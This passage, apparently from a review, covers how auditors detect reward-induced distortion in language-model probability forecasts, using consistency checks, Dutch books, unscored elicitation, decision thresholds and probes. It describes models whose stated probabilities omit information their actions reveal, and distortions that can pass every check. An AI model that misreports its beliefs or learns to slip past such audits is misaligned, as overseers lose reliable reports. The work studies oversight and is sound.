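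An event can't be more likely than another event it guarantees. For example, a bill can't be more likely to pass by June than by December. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who breaks this rule by putting a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40% and by at least 5% at 50%. The probability that two events both happen must also equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second if the first happens. If the bill has a 70% chance of passing, and the president has a 60% chance of signing it if it passes, the chance of both is 42%.

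The auditor can also ask about the same event in different ways. A paraphrase should get the same answer. A forecaster that reports 70% should give odds of 7 to 3 when asked for odds, and 70% for "passes" on a multiple-choice list. The probability should stay the same whether the auditor asks about the bill alone or together with related questions. If a multiple-choice format forces the answers to total 100%, the check on exclusive outcomes can't fail, so the auditor has to ask about each outcome separately.

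Asking for the same probability in a different format is most useful when the training reward applied to only one format. A model that learned to exaggerate percentages may not exaggerate odds. A mismatch between the two answers would reveal a problem, but not which answer is closer to the model's belief.

### Which distortions stay consistent

A forecaster under the linear bonus or the squared penalty passes the negation check, because her reports for an event and its negation move by the same amount in opposite directions. But if she considers three outcomes equally likely, the linear bonus with $\lambda=0.4$ leads her to report about 27% for each, for a total of 80%. Under the squared penalty with $\mu=0.25$, she reports about 37% for each, for a total of 110%.

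These totals are the same however likely each outcome is, provided that no report reaches 0% or 100%. For $k$ exclusive outcomes, the linear bonus gives a total of

$$1-\lambda\left(\tfrac{k}{2}-1\right),$$

which is 40% for five outcomes. Adding outcomes therefore makes the distortion easier to see, and an auditor who suspects this kind of bonus can estimate $\lambda$ from the total.

The table shows what forecasters with consistent beliefs would report. The last column assumes that early outcomes count double and that all the questions are scored on the same dates.

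| Check | Extremizing ($\lambda=0.4$) | Hedging ($\mu=0.25$) | More weight on early outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and negation, with a belief of 70% | 78% + 22% = 100% | 66% + 34% = 100% | 75% + 25% = 100% |
| Three equally likely outcomes | Total of 80% | Total of 110% | Total of 100% |
| Earlier and later deadlines | Right order | Right order | Right order |
| 70% chance of passing, 60% chance of a signature if it passes | Product of 50%, but 39% for both | Product of 38%, but 44% for both | Product matches the report for both |
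| Paraphrase | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |

No consistency check can detect extra weight on early outcomes, because the resulting probabilities are still consistent. Suppose the bill has a 20% chance of passing in the first half of the year, a 50% chance of passing in the second half and a 30% chance of not passing. All the questions are scored when the bill's fate is known, and the forecaster values scores received in the first half twice as much as later ones. Her best reports are 33%, 42% and 25%, which total 100%. An honest forecaster would report the same numbers if she thought the odds of early passage were twice as high.

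Different payment dates can expose the distortion. If the forecaster is paid for each question as soon as its answer is known, she is paid for the question about the first half by the end of June, whatever the answer. She then has no reason to distort that report and gives 20%. She still reports 42% for the second half and 25% for failure, so the total falls to 87%.

Hedging toward the crowd's forecast instead of 50% is also hard to detect, because the midpoint between two consistent sets of probabilities still passes the checks on negation, exclusive outcomes and nested events. But Dragonevskiy notes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) that the midpoints may not be consistent when the reports include conditional probabilities. Suppose the forecaster gives the bill an 80% chance of passing and a 90% chance of a signature if it passes, while the crowd says 40% and 30%. If she reports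 the midpoint on every question, she says 60% for passing, 60% for a signature if it passes, and 42% for both. These reports are inconsistent, because the first two imply a 36% chance of both.

The negation check can detect the distortion caused by the client's bonus for reports of 90% or more. A forecaster who believes an event is 75% likely reports 90% for the event but an honest 25% for its negation, and these add up to 115%. If the client also pays the bonus for reports of 10% or less, she reports 90% and 10%, and passes the check. An entrant in a winner-take-all contest can pass every consistency check while reporting only 0% and 100%, as long as her reports describe one possible course of events.

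### The arbitrage measure

Reports of 50% and 51% for an event and its negation break the rules, but nobody would worry about them. To measure how serious a contradiction is, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, treat each report as a price in an artificial market. A trader who moves the price of an event from $p_0$ to $p$ earns $\log p-\log p_0$ if the event happens and $\log(1-p)-\log(1-p_0)$ if it doesn't. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee by correcting the prices. For a report $a$ on an event and $b$ on its negation, it is

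$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

Suppose a forecaster gives the bill an 85% chance of passing and a 30% chance of failing. The trader's best correction is to change these to about 78% and 22%. If the bill passes, she loses 0.080 on the first price and gains 0.114 on the second. If it fails, she gains 0.363 and loses 0.330. Her profit is about 0.033 in both cases.

Paleka and colleagues count a contradiction as a violation if the measure reaches 0.01, which corresponds to reports of 50% and 60% for an event and its negation. Those reports total ten points more than 100%, and an error of the same size scores higher near 0% and 100%. For example, reports of 89% and 1% total ten points less than 100% and score about 0.057. Because every check uses the same unit of profit, the researchers can also add up violations of different rules.

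Researchers applied ten consistency checks to models that were current in 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most models answered 500 sets of related questions per check, with each question asked separately. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, violated the negation rule in 58% of the sets based on questions from forecasting platforms and 52% of those based on news articles. It did better on the check for pairs where one event implied the other, violating that rule in 27% and 18% of the sets, respectively.

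More consistent forecasters tended to have better (lower) Brier scores. The correlation between total violations and the Brier score was 0.62 for the platform questions and 0.49 for the news questions. For one of the checks on conditional forecasts, the correlations were higher, at 0.92 and 0.71. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on platform questions but −0.36 on news questions, where the more consistent forecasters tended to have worse scores. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlation therefore supports using consistency as a rough guide to skill, but it is little evidence that the checks detect distorted reports.

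Later models still contradict themselves. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a web search tool and 1,587 forecasting questions from 2026, along with related questions that another model had written. Its reports for an event and its negation typically missed a total of 100% by 22 percentage points, and its reports for larger sets of exclusive outcomes missed it by 47 points. (These are the square roots of the average squared errors.)

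### Dutch books on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, test a whole set of reports at once instead of checking selected rules. They chose 100 combinations of a stock and a date in late 2025 and gave each model the stock's 60 previous daily returns. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of each of the 14 events these ranges can form, excluding the impossible and the certain one. One such event is a return in either of the two middle ranges. The models answered each question in a separate session.

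A computer program then searched for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also tests language models for Dutch books, but records only whether one exists, because a bettor can make any profit larger by raising the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar avoid this problem by measuring profit per unit of total stake. If the largest such profit is 0.05, the auditor could make the whole set consistent by changing each report by at most five percentage points, and at least one report would have to change by at least that much.

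In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave 40% and 38.33% for the two middle ranges but 81.67% for a return in either of them. A bettor who bets a third of her stake on each range and a third against the combined event makes a profit of about 0.011 whatever the return is.

This was an unusually large contradiction for GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Turtel and colleagues trained with five different scores. Its average profit was 0.002, the lowest of the 15 models, while Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 0.199. Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more consistent models were usually more accurate.

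These averages show how well the test could detect a distortion in each model. If the four ranges were equally likely, the linear bonus with $\lambda=0.4$ would lower each reported probability from 25% to 15%, and the guaranteed profit would be 0.10. This profit is about 50 times the average for GPT-OSS-120B, so the distortion would be easy to detect in that model. In Mistral Small 3.2, contradictions twice as large as this profit could hide the distortion.

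Andrews and Sarkar also varied how they asked GPT-OSS-120B the questions. Asking about an event and its negation in the same prompt lowered the profit, while pairing less closely related events raised it. When one prompt contained all 14 questions, the profit fell almost to zero. The model could evidently make its answers consistent when the questions appeared together, so an auditor looking for contradictions should ask them separately.

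More information didn't always make the answers more consistent. The profit fell when the prompt listed how often past returns had landed in each range, but rose sharply when the prompt told the model to do the counting itself and then apply judgment. A news headline about the company also raised the profit. Even a note from the user about having had coffee that morning made the answers significantly less consistent. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but guessed 70%. Some of these notes increased the profit about tenfold.

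An auditor who compares two versions of a model has to use identical prompts, because a small change in wording could have a larger effect than the reward. The results come from one kind of question, and only GPT-OSS-120B was tested on all the variations. A model that can estimate probabilities from a list of past returns may contradict itself far more on political events.

### Noise, misreading and different evidence

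Contradictions can come from random variation in a forecaster's answers to the same question, so an auditor should measure that variation before comparing answers to different questions. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times and found that 95% of its answers were the same all five times, so random variation explains little of its inconsistency.

GPT-5.1 was noisier. Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of each question, which should remove 90% of the squared error if the error is pure noise. Averaging removed 76% of the error on the negation check but only 21% on larger sets of exclusive outcomes. If the runs were independent, about 15% of the original error was systematic on the negation check, compared with about 76% on the larger sets. The figure for the larger sets deserves more attention, because extremizing and hedging would distort the total probability of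 those sets but wouldn't affect the negation check.

The direction of the error would help to tell the two apart. Extremizing makes the totals too low for sets of three or more outcomes, and hedging makes them too high. Yuan and colleagues report squared errors, which don't show the direction. If a single total typically misses by 47 points, an auditor needs about 45 independent sets of three outcomes to detect the 20-point shortfall that $\lambda=0.4$ would cause. By the same standard, the outcome tests needed about 260 resolved questions to detect this bonus. An untrained model's totals may already be too low, so the auditor should compare totals from before and after training, which takes about 90 sets for each model.

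Yuan and colleagues also deliberately extremized GPT-5.1's reports, using a formula that turns 70% into 81%. Violations rose by 28% for the rules that require probabilities to total 100%. The checks responded to a known distortion, but the increase was modest because the model's existing contradictions were already so large.

The question writer can also make mistakes. If two supposed opposites leave room for a third outcome, a forecaster can honestly give them probabilities that total less than 100%. Yuan and colleagues had a language model screen the related questions, then checked 50 approved sets of each type by hand. They found no errors, so an error rate above 6% is unlikely for any type.

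Errors in reading a model's answers are harder to notice. Dragonevskiy estimated probabilities from the words that small models were most likely to produce first, using Russian yes-or-no questions, English true-or-false questions and a numbered list. In an early run, the label for one option matched the beginning of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the recorded answers. Answers from the numbered list barely agreed with those from the other two formats. Comparing formats exposed both problems, but an auditor might easily have mistaken either for a contradiction in the model's reports.

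The models still contradicted themselves without the faulty format. A bettor could guarantee an average profit of 0.15 per unit staked by betting on the differences between a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers in Russian and English. The profit was 0.064 for the seven-billion-parameter version. Most of the other checks, which stayed within one format, found little inconsistency. The larger model contradicted itself mostly on facts it was unsure of, such as which of two mountains is higher, and was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities.

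Honest reports can also contradict each other because the forecaster searched separately for each question. She may find different articles when she looks up whether a candidate will win by at least 1% and whether the same candidate will win by at least 5%, and each report may be well supported by what she read. An auditor can rule out this cause by supplying the same articles for both questions.

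### Consistency before and after training

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* provides the most direct comparison. It applies the ten checks of Paleka and colleagues to Qwen3-8B before and after reward training, using questions about events up to 2028. The average arbitrage measure fell by 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026. Violations fell by 67% when one event implied another and by 75% on a check that compares the chance of two events both happening with the chance of each. But the measure rose from 0.043 to 0.063 on the negation check. For an event near 50%, this is roughly equivalent to a contradiction growing from 20 points to 24.

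The reward was proper, so this experiment can't show what a distorting reward would do. A tendency to answer too high or too low regardless of the wording would produce the rise in negation errors. The rise doesn't look like the result of extremizing or hedging around 50%, which would keep the probabilities of a question and its negation adding up to 100%. The training data may have contributed, because only about 2,000 of the 54,000 questions had yes-or-no answers, while all the checks use yes-or-no questions.

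Dragonevskiy's experiments also show that training on a proper score can leave a model less consistent. He trained a small model on factual yes-or-no questions with a logarithmic loss. Accuracy on new questions rose from 55% to 83%, but the average guaranteed profit rose from 0.004 to 0.020 on a check of comparisons, where the model must accept that A is larger than C if A is larger than B and B is larger than C. An increase in contradictions after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward was at fault.

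Neither study trains the same model with and without a distorting term. A trainer could train one copy on the Brier score alone and another on the Brier score plus a linear bonus. If the bonus changed the reports as the formula predicts, the second copy's totals for sets of three outcomes should be lower than the first's, and its negation errors should be about the same.

### Consistent but wrong

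A forecaster can pass every consistency check and still be useless. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always says 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks. In Dragonevskiy's tests, the seven-billion-parameter model gave nearly certain answers to most questions, which partly explains its apparent consistency.

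It is also easy to make reports consistent without making them better. Yuan and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1's reports with the nearest consistent set, which removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. They then gave GPT-5.1 its own reports and a list of the rules, and asked it to make the reports consistent. This also removed every violation, but it made the Brier score 4% worse.

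If trainers reward a model for passing consistency checks, a good result is no longer much evidence of its honesty. Dragonevskiy penalized a small model for contradicting itself and rewarded it for correct answers to factual questions. Contradictions on the negation check almost disappeared, but two of the four runs failed, either by answering 50% to everything or by giving extreme answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth. Adding a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known largely prevented these failures. Eight of ten runs then met his standard for stability, with accuracy slightly above that of a model trained without the consistency penalty.

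Training on the checks can improve forecasts if the reward also includes a proper score. Yuan and colleagues trained a second model to revise GPT-5.1's reports after reading its reasoning on all the related questions. The revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3% and cut violations by more than 80% on every check. But the reward also included a penalty for moving away from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, which encourages the second model to shade its reports toward them. Because the second model was trained to be consistent, its consistency isn't evidence that the penalty left its reports undistorted.

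An auditor could respond by keeping some checks out of training. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its own reports using selected checks, and found no reliable improvement on the others, so those would still have revealed the problem. But Dragonevskiy's training covered only negation and differences between formats, and it also reduced contradictions in comparisons. A model can therefore learn to pass a check that its trainers never used.

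## The case for asking without a reward

A forecaster can distort all her reports to gain reward and still keep them consistent with one another. Supporters of unrewarded elicitation would therefore also ask her for the same probability when her answer won't be scored. The difference between the two answers should show the direction and size of any distortion, and it can be measured without knowing the outcomes.

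An auditor who questions a person can stop paying for the answers. A language model is rewarded during training, before the auditor questions it, so the auditor has to find an answer that the training did not affect. The auditor could question the model without mentioning a score, infer its belief from its choices, read its internal state, or question a copy saved before the reward training.

### An experiment with paid participants

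In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, the economists Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) varied what people knew about a reward while keeping the reward the same. Participants reported the probability that the experimenters had picked one urn rather than another. They knew the odds of the pick before they saw any evidence, so the researchers knew what an honest first report would be. The researchers told one group only that honest reports gave the best chance of winning a prize, and showed another group how each possible report would affect that chance.

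The prize was fixed, and a report $p$ won it with probability $1-(p-y)^2$. Because only the chance of winning varies, even someone who dislikes risk should report honestly. But the incentive is weak. A participant who knows the probability is 70% wins 79% of the time if she reports 70% and 78% of the time if she reports 60%. Reporting 60% lowers her chance of winning from 91% to 84% if the event happens, and raises it from 51% to 64% if it doesn't. Someone who compares these two changes without weighting them by how likely each outcome is may think 60% is the better report.

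Participants who saw the detailed incentives gave false reports more often, and these tended toward 50%. When the researchers let people choose among the pairs of winning chances without reporting a probability, most did not choose the best pair. So people may hedge even under a proper score, and knowing more about the score can make them hedge more.

The experiment supports comparing answers under different descriptions of a reward, but it had no unrewarded condition, because both groups expected to be paid for accuracy. It also had two advantages that an audit of a language model lacks. The researchers knew the honest answer, and the incentive could affect participants only during the experiment.

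### Mentioning a score to a model

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked language models for the probability that a patient had a certain disease. One prompt asked only for the probability, and another said that the answer would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the answers to the two prompts differed about as much as repeated answers to the same prompt. For Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model, they differed substantially more. Squared error is a strictly proper score, so mentioning it gives an honest forecaster no reason to change her answer.

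Some models react strongly to such a mention. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had models play a game in which another participant reports the color of a chip and the model states the probability that the report is true. In some sessions, they wrote in the prompt that a quadratic score, equivalent to the Brier score, would apply to the stated probability, and in others they mentioned no score. Neither kind of session revealed whether the reports were true, so comparing them isolates the effect of mentioning the score.

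GPT-5.6 Luna, at its low reasoning setting, gave an average answer of 81% when it was not scored. When it was scored, it answered exactly 50% in at least 97% of first rounds and stayed there for all twelve rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 50% less often when scored, in 10 to 27% of sessions compared with 50 to 90% of unscored ones. Scoring did not change Claude Opus 5's answers.

If Luna believed 81%, answering 50% lowered its expected score from about 0.85 to 0.75, so the score gave it no reason to do so. It may have hedged anyway, since 50% guarantees 0.75. Or the mention of a score may have made it give more weight to how little it knew about the participant, and 50% could then be its honest answer. The prompt also described 50% as the value for no information. Small changes in wording also affected answers. In a pilot, a sentence warning that hedging toward 50% loses points had moved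 one answer from 50% to 100%, so Arnold and colleagues removed it.

The researchers did not train any of these models on the score, so an auditor who finds a gap between a trained model's scored and unscored answers can't assume that training caused it. The auditor should measure the same gap in a copy of the model from before training and subtract it. The game also concerns a participant's reliability, about which the model had almost no evidence, so reactions may be weaker on forecasting questions with several relevant articles.

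Even payoffs that don't depend on the stated probability can change it. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, first asked small models for a probability from the evidence alone. In a new session, they gave the same evidence and the loss from each possible mistake, and asked for a probability and a decision. The losses contain no information about the event, so the probability should have stayed the same, but the models often changed it.

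To recognize a real shift, the auditor has to know how much the answers vary by chance. The researchers compared the average of five answers given without payoffs with a single answer given with them. Let $\sigma_A$ be the standard deviation of the answers without payoffs and $\sigma_C$ that of the answers with them. If the payoffs have no effect, the average gap between the two figures is still about

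$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_C^2+\tfrac{\sigma_A^2}{5}}.$$

If both standard deviations are 10 percentage points, this comes to about 9 points, so a gap of that size would not be evidence of distortion. Asking more often reduces the noise. With the same variation, about 25 answers with a stated score and 25 without are enough to detect an 8-point shift on one question 80% of the time.

The same researchers trained the models to repeat their first probability when payoffs appeared and to choose the action it implied. This made the models substantially more coherent. However, the training target was the model's own first probability. If that was already distorted, the model would learn to repeat the distortion, and comparing its reports before and after payoffs appeared would no longer reveal it.

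### Testing whether actions contain extra information

A forecaster's choices may draw on a belief that her stated probability misrepresents. Yamin, Tang and colleagues test for this by asking a model for a probability in one session and an action in another. The actions in their medical tasks were to diagnose the disease, to rule it out, or to defer the decision. If the stated probability $p$ contains everything the model knows about the outcome $y$, its action $a$ should not improve a prediction already based on $p$:

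$$\Pr(y=1\mid p,a)=\Pr(y=1\mid p).$$

Suppose a model reports a 70% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, and 70 of them have the disease. The model diagnoses the disease in 60 of the patients, of whom 54 have it, and defers on the other 40, of whom 16 have it. The reports are perfectly calibrated, but the disease rate is 90% among the patients it diagnosed and 40% among those it deferred on, so the model used information in its choices that it left out of its reports.

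This test suits rewards that lead a forecaster to give the same report for different beliefs. For example, under the early bonus for reports of 90% or more, a forecaster's actions can show when she reports 90% but believes the probability is lower.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues ran the test on four medical tasks with GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In all 16 combinations of task and model, the actions contained information about the outcome that the stated probabilities did not, and recalibrating the probabilities did not remove this extra information. The researchers measured its size by comparing the squared error of predictions made with and without the action. Adding the action reduced the error by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek, though DeepSeek's average could easily be due to chance.

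The researchers also checked whether the actions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The actions clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly failed to in one, Llama on childhood fevers. The researchers prove that a model that passes both tests behaves like a nearly rational agent whose beliefs are the stated probabilities. They add that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

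A much simpler distortion can also pass the tests. Suppose a forecaster always turns 70% into 78% and 60% into 64%, as the linear bonus encourages. Each report still corresponds to exactly one belief, so an observer who has seen her report learns nothing more from her actions. If she diagnoses the disease whenever she believes it is at least 70% likely, she looks like an honest forecaster who diagnoses it only at 78% or higher. The tests can't distinguish the two because the researchers allow the model any preferences about mistakes.

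An honest model can also fail if its reports vary randomly around its belief, because its action then gives more information about that belief and improves the prediction. This is more likely when the report and the action come from separate sessions, since the model may reach a different belief in each. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), two models wrote several lines of reasoning about the same case and stated probabilities after each one. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from which reasoning the model had written. An auditor can reduce this problem by saving one piece of reasoning and asking for both the probability and the action after it.

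### Finding the point where the decision changes

If the auditor states the costs of each mistake, the model's choices can reveal a belief on the probability scale. Suppose a false alarm costs $c_{FP}$ and a missed event costs $c_{FN}$. Acting is the cheaper choice on average when the probability of the event is at least

$$\tau = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

If the penalty is 7 for a false alarm and 3 for a missed event, the threshold is 70%. The auditor can vary the penalties to move the threshold from 10% to 90% and see where the model stops acting. A model that acts at a threshold of 70% but not at 80% behaves as if its belief lies between these two values. If it reports 90%, its report is inconsistent with its choices.

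Such a set of decisions is closely related to the Brier score. Let $\ell_\tau$ be the loss from a decision with threshold $\tau$, where a false alarm costs $\tau$ and a missed event costs $1-\tau$. If a forecaster acts whenever her report $p$ is at least $\tau$, then

$$(p-y)^2 = 2\int_0^1 \ell_\tau\,d\tau.$$

The Brier score is therefore twice the forecaster's average loss over all possible thresholds. If she makes every decision well, her choices reveal the probability she would honestly report under the Brier score. These choices are still rewarded, strictly speaking, because they have stated payoffs, but the payoffs come from the decision and need not include the term that distorted the report.

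In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models tables of past cases and asked for a probability and, separately, for decisions at nine thresholds. In the probability prompt, they stated a quadratic score and explained that honest reporting was best, so the study compares scored reports with choices.

A model's choices reveal a single belief only if it acts at every threshold below some point and at none above it. With five features to consider, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning did this in every case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96%, Llama 4 in 56%, and Qwen 3.6 without reasoning in 45%. In those cases, the stated and revealed probabilities were closer together for GPT-5.5 with reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for Llama and Qwen. A gap between a weaker model's stated and revealed probabilities is therefore hard to attribute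 to its reward.

Models can also misapply the costs. To check for this, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for the decision. It reliably chose the action the probability implied with medium reasoning, and did so 87 to 90% of the time without reasoning. An auditor should run this check first, because a model that can't apply a known probability will appear to hold a different belief from the one it states.

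Nine thresholds are also too widely spaced to detect small distortions. If a forecaster's decisions switch between the 70% and 80% thresholds, it could believe 71% and report 79% without the audit showing a mismatch. To catch an eight-point exaggeration reliably, the auditor needs thresholds a few points apart and enough repeated decisions to distinguish it from random variation.

### How much one stated probability tells an observer

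Smolin and Wilder infer a model's belief from many of its answers at once. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case, the models answered 16 prompts, including a request for a numerical probability and 13 decisions. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number, interpreted as the belief, influences all 16 answers. For the most capable models, this number predicted answers that the researchers had left out of the fitting, including answers to kinds of prompts that the fitting had not used.

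For the best models, the stated numerical probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from all the other answers. The figure was much lower for weak models. Performance here is the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, minus the 50% that guessing would achieve. For example, if the inferred belief ordered 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability ordered 87%, the stated probability would achieve $0.37/0.40$, or about 93%, of the inferred belief's performance.

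This is good evidence that a capable model's stated probability contains most of what guides its decisions in these areas. The number could still be distorted, because raising every 70% to 78% and every 60% to 64% would leave the order of the cases unchanged. Smolin and Wilder also use the stated probabilities to set the scale of the inferred belief, so any exaggeration in the reports would carry over to it.

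Smolin and Wilder's experiments with instructed thresholds provide a check on the scale. They told the model to act above a certain probability, or stated costs or betting odds that implied the same threshold, and estimated the inferred belief at which it began to act. If the linear bonus with $\lambda=0.4$ had distorted the reports, a model that applied a 20% threshold to its real belief would appear to switch at 8%. Of the three models for which they show these thresholds, GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, came closest to the instructed values. Models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was a bet, which could reflect risk aversion. The test used thresholds from 5% to about 33%, so it provides little evidence about exaggeration at high probabilities.

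Bets whose size the model chooses are harder to interpret. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested three models on predicting whether other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition, they could bet up to 100,000 units of a fictional currency on each prediction, at even odds. The models were right on 168 of the 170 bets of 40,000 or more, and on 74% of the bets of 1,000 or less.

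Bet sizes contained information about confidence, but they don't translate directly into probabilities. The total bet in a round could not exceed the model's balance, so a model maximizing its expected balance would bet the maximum on its surest predictions and little on the rest, even if it was 80% sure of them. The condition without bets asked only for yes-or-no predictions, so the experiment can't show whether a reward distorts stated probabilities.

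### Reading confidence from the model's internal state

Some researchers use a probe instead of the model's answers. A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers inside a neural network as its input. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained for forecasting with reinforcement learning. They left the model unchanged and trained a probe to predict whether each of the model's answers would prove correct.

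On 3,020 test answers, the probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The model was overconfident at the top of its range. Answers given about 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those given about 75% were right 44% of the time. On two sets of questions from other news sources, the probe's error was again lower, by 0.025 and 0.038.

The probe's lower error does not show that the model privately held better probabilities and overstated them, because the probe learned from outcomes how often answers of each kind were correct. If 93% were the model's actual internal estimate for answers that are right 70% of the time, the same training would still lead the probe to output 70%. A simple table that replaces 93% with 70% and 75% with 44% would also reduce the error, without using the model's internal state.

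The ranking results also suggest recalibration. The probe's probability was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the model's stated confidence. If the probe had found useful information missing from the model's reports, it would probably have ranked the answers better.

In a separate test on mathematics problems, Sarfati and colleagues compared a probe with recalibrated stated confidence. They used a model they had trained with DCPO, which separates the training of answers from the training of confidence. The recalibrated confidence had a lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 versus 0.143), but the probe was better at ranking answers. An auditor who wants to show that a probe has found more than a calibration error should make the same comparison on forecasts.

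The result for another model, GLM-4.5-Air, is harder to explain as recalibration. The probe ranked right answers above wrong ones 78% of the time, compared with 69% for stated confidence. It kept a clear advantage after the researchers removed cases in which the model's reasoning already contained a probability. The internal state therefore held information about correctness that the stated confidence lacked. This doesn't show that the model used that information as a belief, because a probe trained on outcomes can pick up any pattern that helps predict them.

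A probe could test for distortion more directly if it were trained on the model's reports instead of on outcomes. Suppose the early bonus applied only to questions marked urgent. The auditor could train the probe to reproduce the model's reports on questions that never carried the bonus, then apply it to the urgent ones. If the model reports 90% on an urgent question and the probe gives 75%, the model may still be forming the lower estimate before reporting a higher one. If the two agree, the training may have changed the internal estimate as well.

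### When the distortion remains without the score

The main objection to asking without a reward is that reward training changes the model's parameters, and those changes remain even if an auditor removes every mention of a score from the prompt. If training has taught the model to report 78% where it would otherwise have reported 70%, it may still report 78% when no reward is offered.

Training prompts often contain no mention of a score for an auditor to remove. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and rewarded it for reporting probabilities close to the true ones. Their training prompts contained the evidence and a request for a probability, but no mention of the reward, which the training program calculated afterwards. An auditor who questions such a model "without a reward" repeats the conditions it was trained under, so two identical answers don't show whether the reward distorted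 them.

The comparison can work if the model has learned to distort its probabilities only when it sees a cue. A trainer could arrange this by mentioning the bonus in every training prompt where it applies and using the plain Brier score for the rest. Exaggerating would then raise the model's score only when the prompt mentions the bonus, so removing the mention should make the model answer as it learned to under the plain Brier score. Some of the exaggeration may still carry over to prompts that don't mention the bonus.

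Choices offer partial protection, because rewards for reports don't fully carry over to decisions. The table shows what changed when Sun and colleagues trained on reports alone. The first two results columns give the change in average decision loss, where 1 is the largest possible loss and negative changes are improvements. The last column gives the change in how often the model's decisions matched its reports.

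| Task | Loss if decisions followed the reports | Loss from decisions made in separate sessions | Agreement between reports and decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables of synthetic data | −0.045 | −0.031 | +9.5 points |
| Hail forecasts | −0.125 | −0.024 | −16.4 points |
| Clinical notes | −0.079 | −0.025 | −3.8 points |

In the hail task, the reports improved about five times as much as the decisions. When the model's own report stayed in the conversation, the decisions improved far more, by 0.111. So the model could use the better probability when it was visible but didn't always produce it when asked only for a decision. Training on decisions alone had the opposite effect, lowering the loss from hail decisions by 0.184 but the loss implied by the reports by only 0.020.

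If a distorting reward works in the same way, decisions in separate sessions may stay closer to the original belief and reveal the distortion. But the hail results show that this test can also mislead. Agreement between the reports and the decisions fell by 16 points there, even though the reward was proper and the reports became much more accurate. An auditor who treated the decisions as the model's real belief would have trusted the improved reports less than the earlier ones.

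The objection still allows one comparison, with a copy of the model that the reward never affected. The simplest choice is the model as it was before reward training, provided that both copies receive the same articles. But training usually improves forecasts as well. Suppose the earlier copy gives 60%, the trained one gives 78% and the evidence supports 70%. Ten of the 18 points are an improvement and eight are a distortion, but the auditor can see only the total.

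To separate the two, the trainer can use the two trained copies suggested for consistency checks, one rewarded with the Brier score alone and the other with the combined score. Both copies learn to read the evidence from the same questions, but only the combined score rewards distortion. Under the linear bonus with $\lambda=0.4$, for example, the copy trained on the combined score should report 78% when the other reports 70%. Training runs differ by chance, so the trainer should repeat each one several times before attributing a difference to the bonus.

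This comparison measures how the extra term changed the reports, whatever the prompt says about scoring. Only someone who can train the model can run the comparison. If the model was built on a public one, auditors can at least query the original, as they could with Qwen3-8B, the base model for Eternis-Forecaster. If the model is closed and no earlier version is available, they can examine only its answers and choices, and the training may have changed both.

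## Whether the forecaster commits too early

A forecaster who stops reading to earn a speed reward can pass every test described so far. In the earlier example, she honestly reports 70% and skips a second article that was equally likely to move her to 90% or to 50%. Her reports are calibrated and consistent, and they don't change when nobody scores them, but reading the article would have improved her expected Brier score by 0.04.

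To find this loss, an auditor has to examine when the forecast became fixed and what evidence it left out. A forecaster may stop looking for evidence, or she may keep reading but no longer update her forecast. Most tests of timing detect only one of these faults.

### Answering before reasoning

One test is to make a model answer before it reasons. Sarfati and colleagues did this with Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a larger version of the forecasting model they probed. They forced it to answer at once by adding an empty reasoning block and then the opening of an answer to the prompt. For each question, they compared ten forced answers with ten given after normal reasoning.

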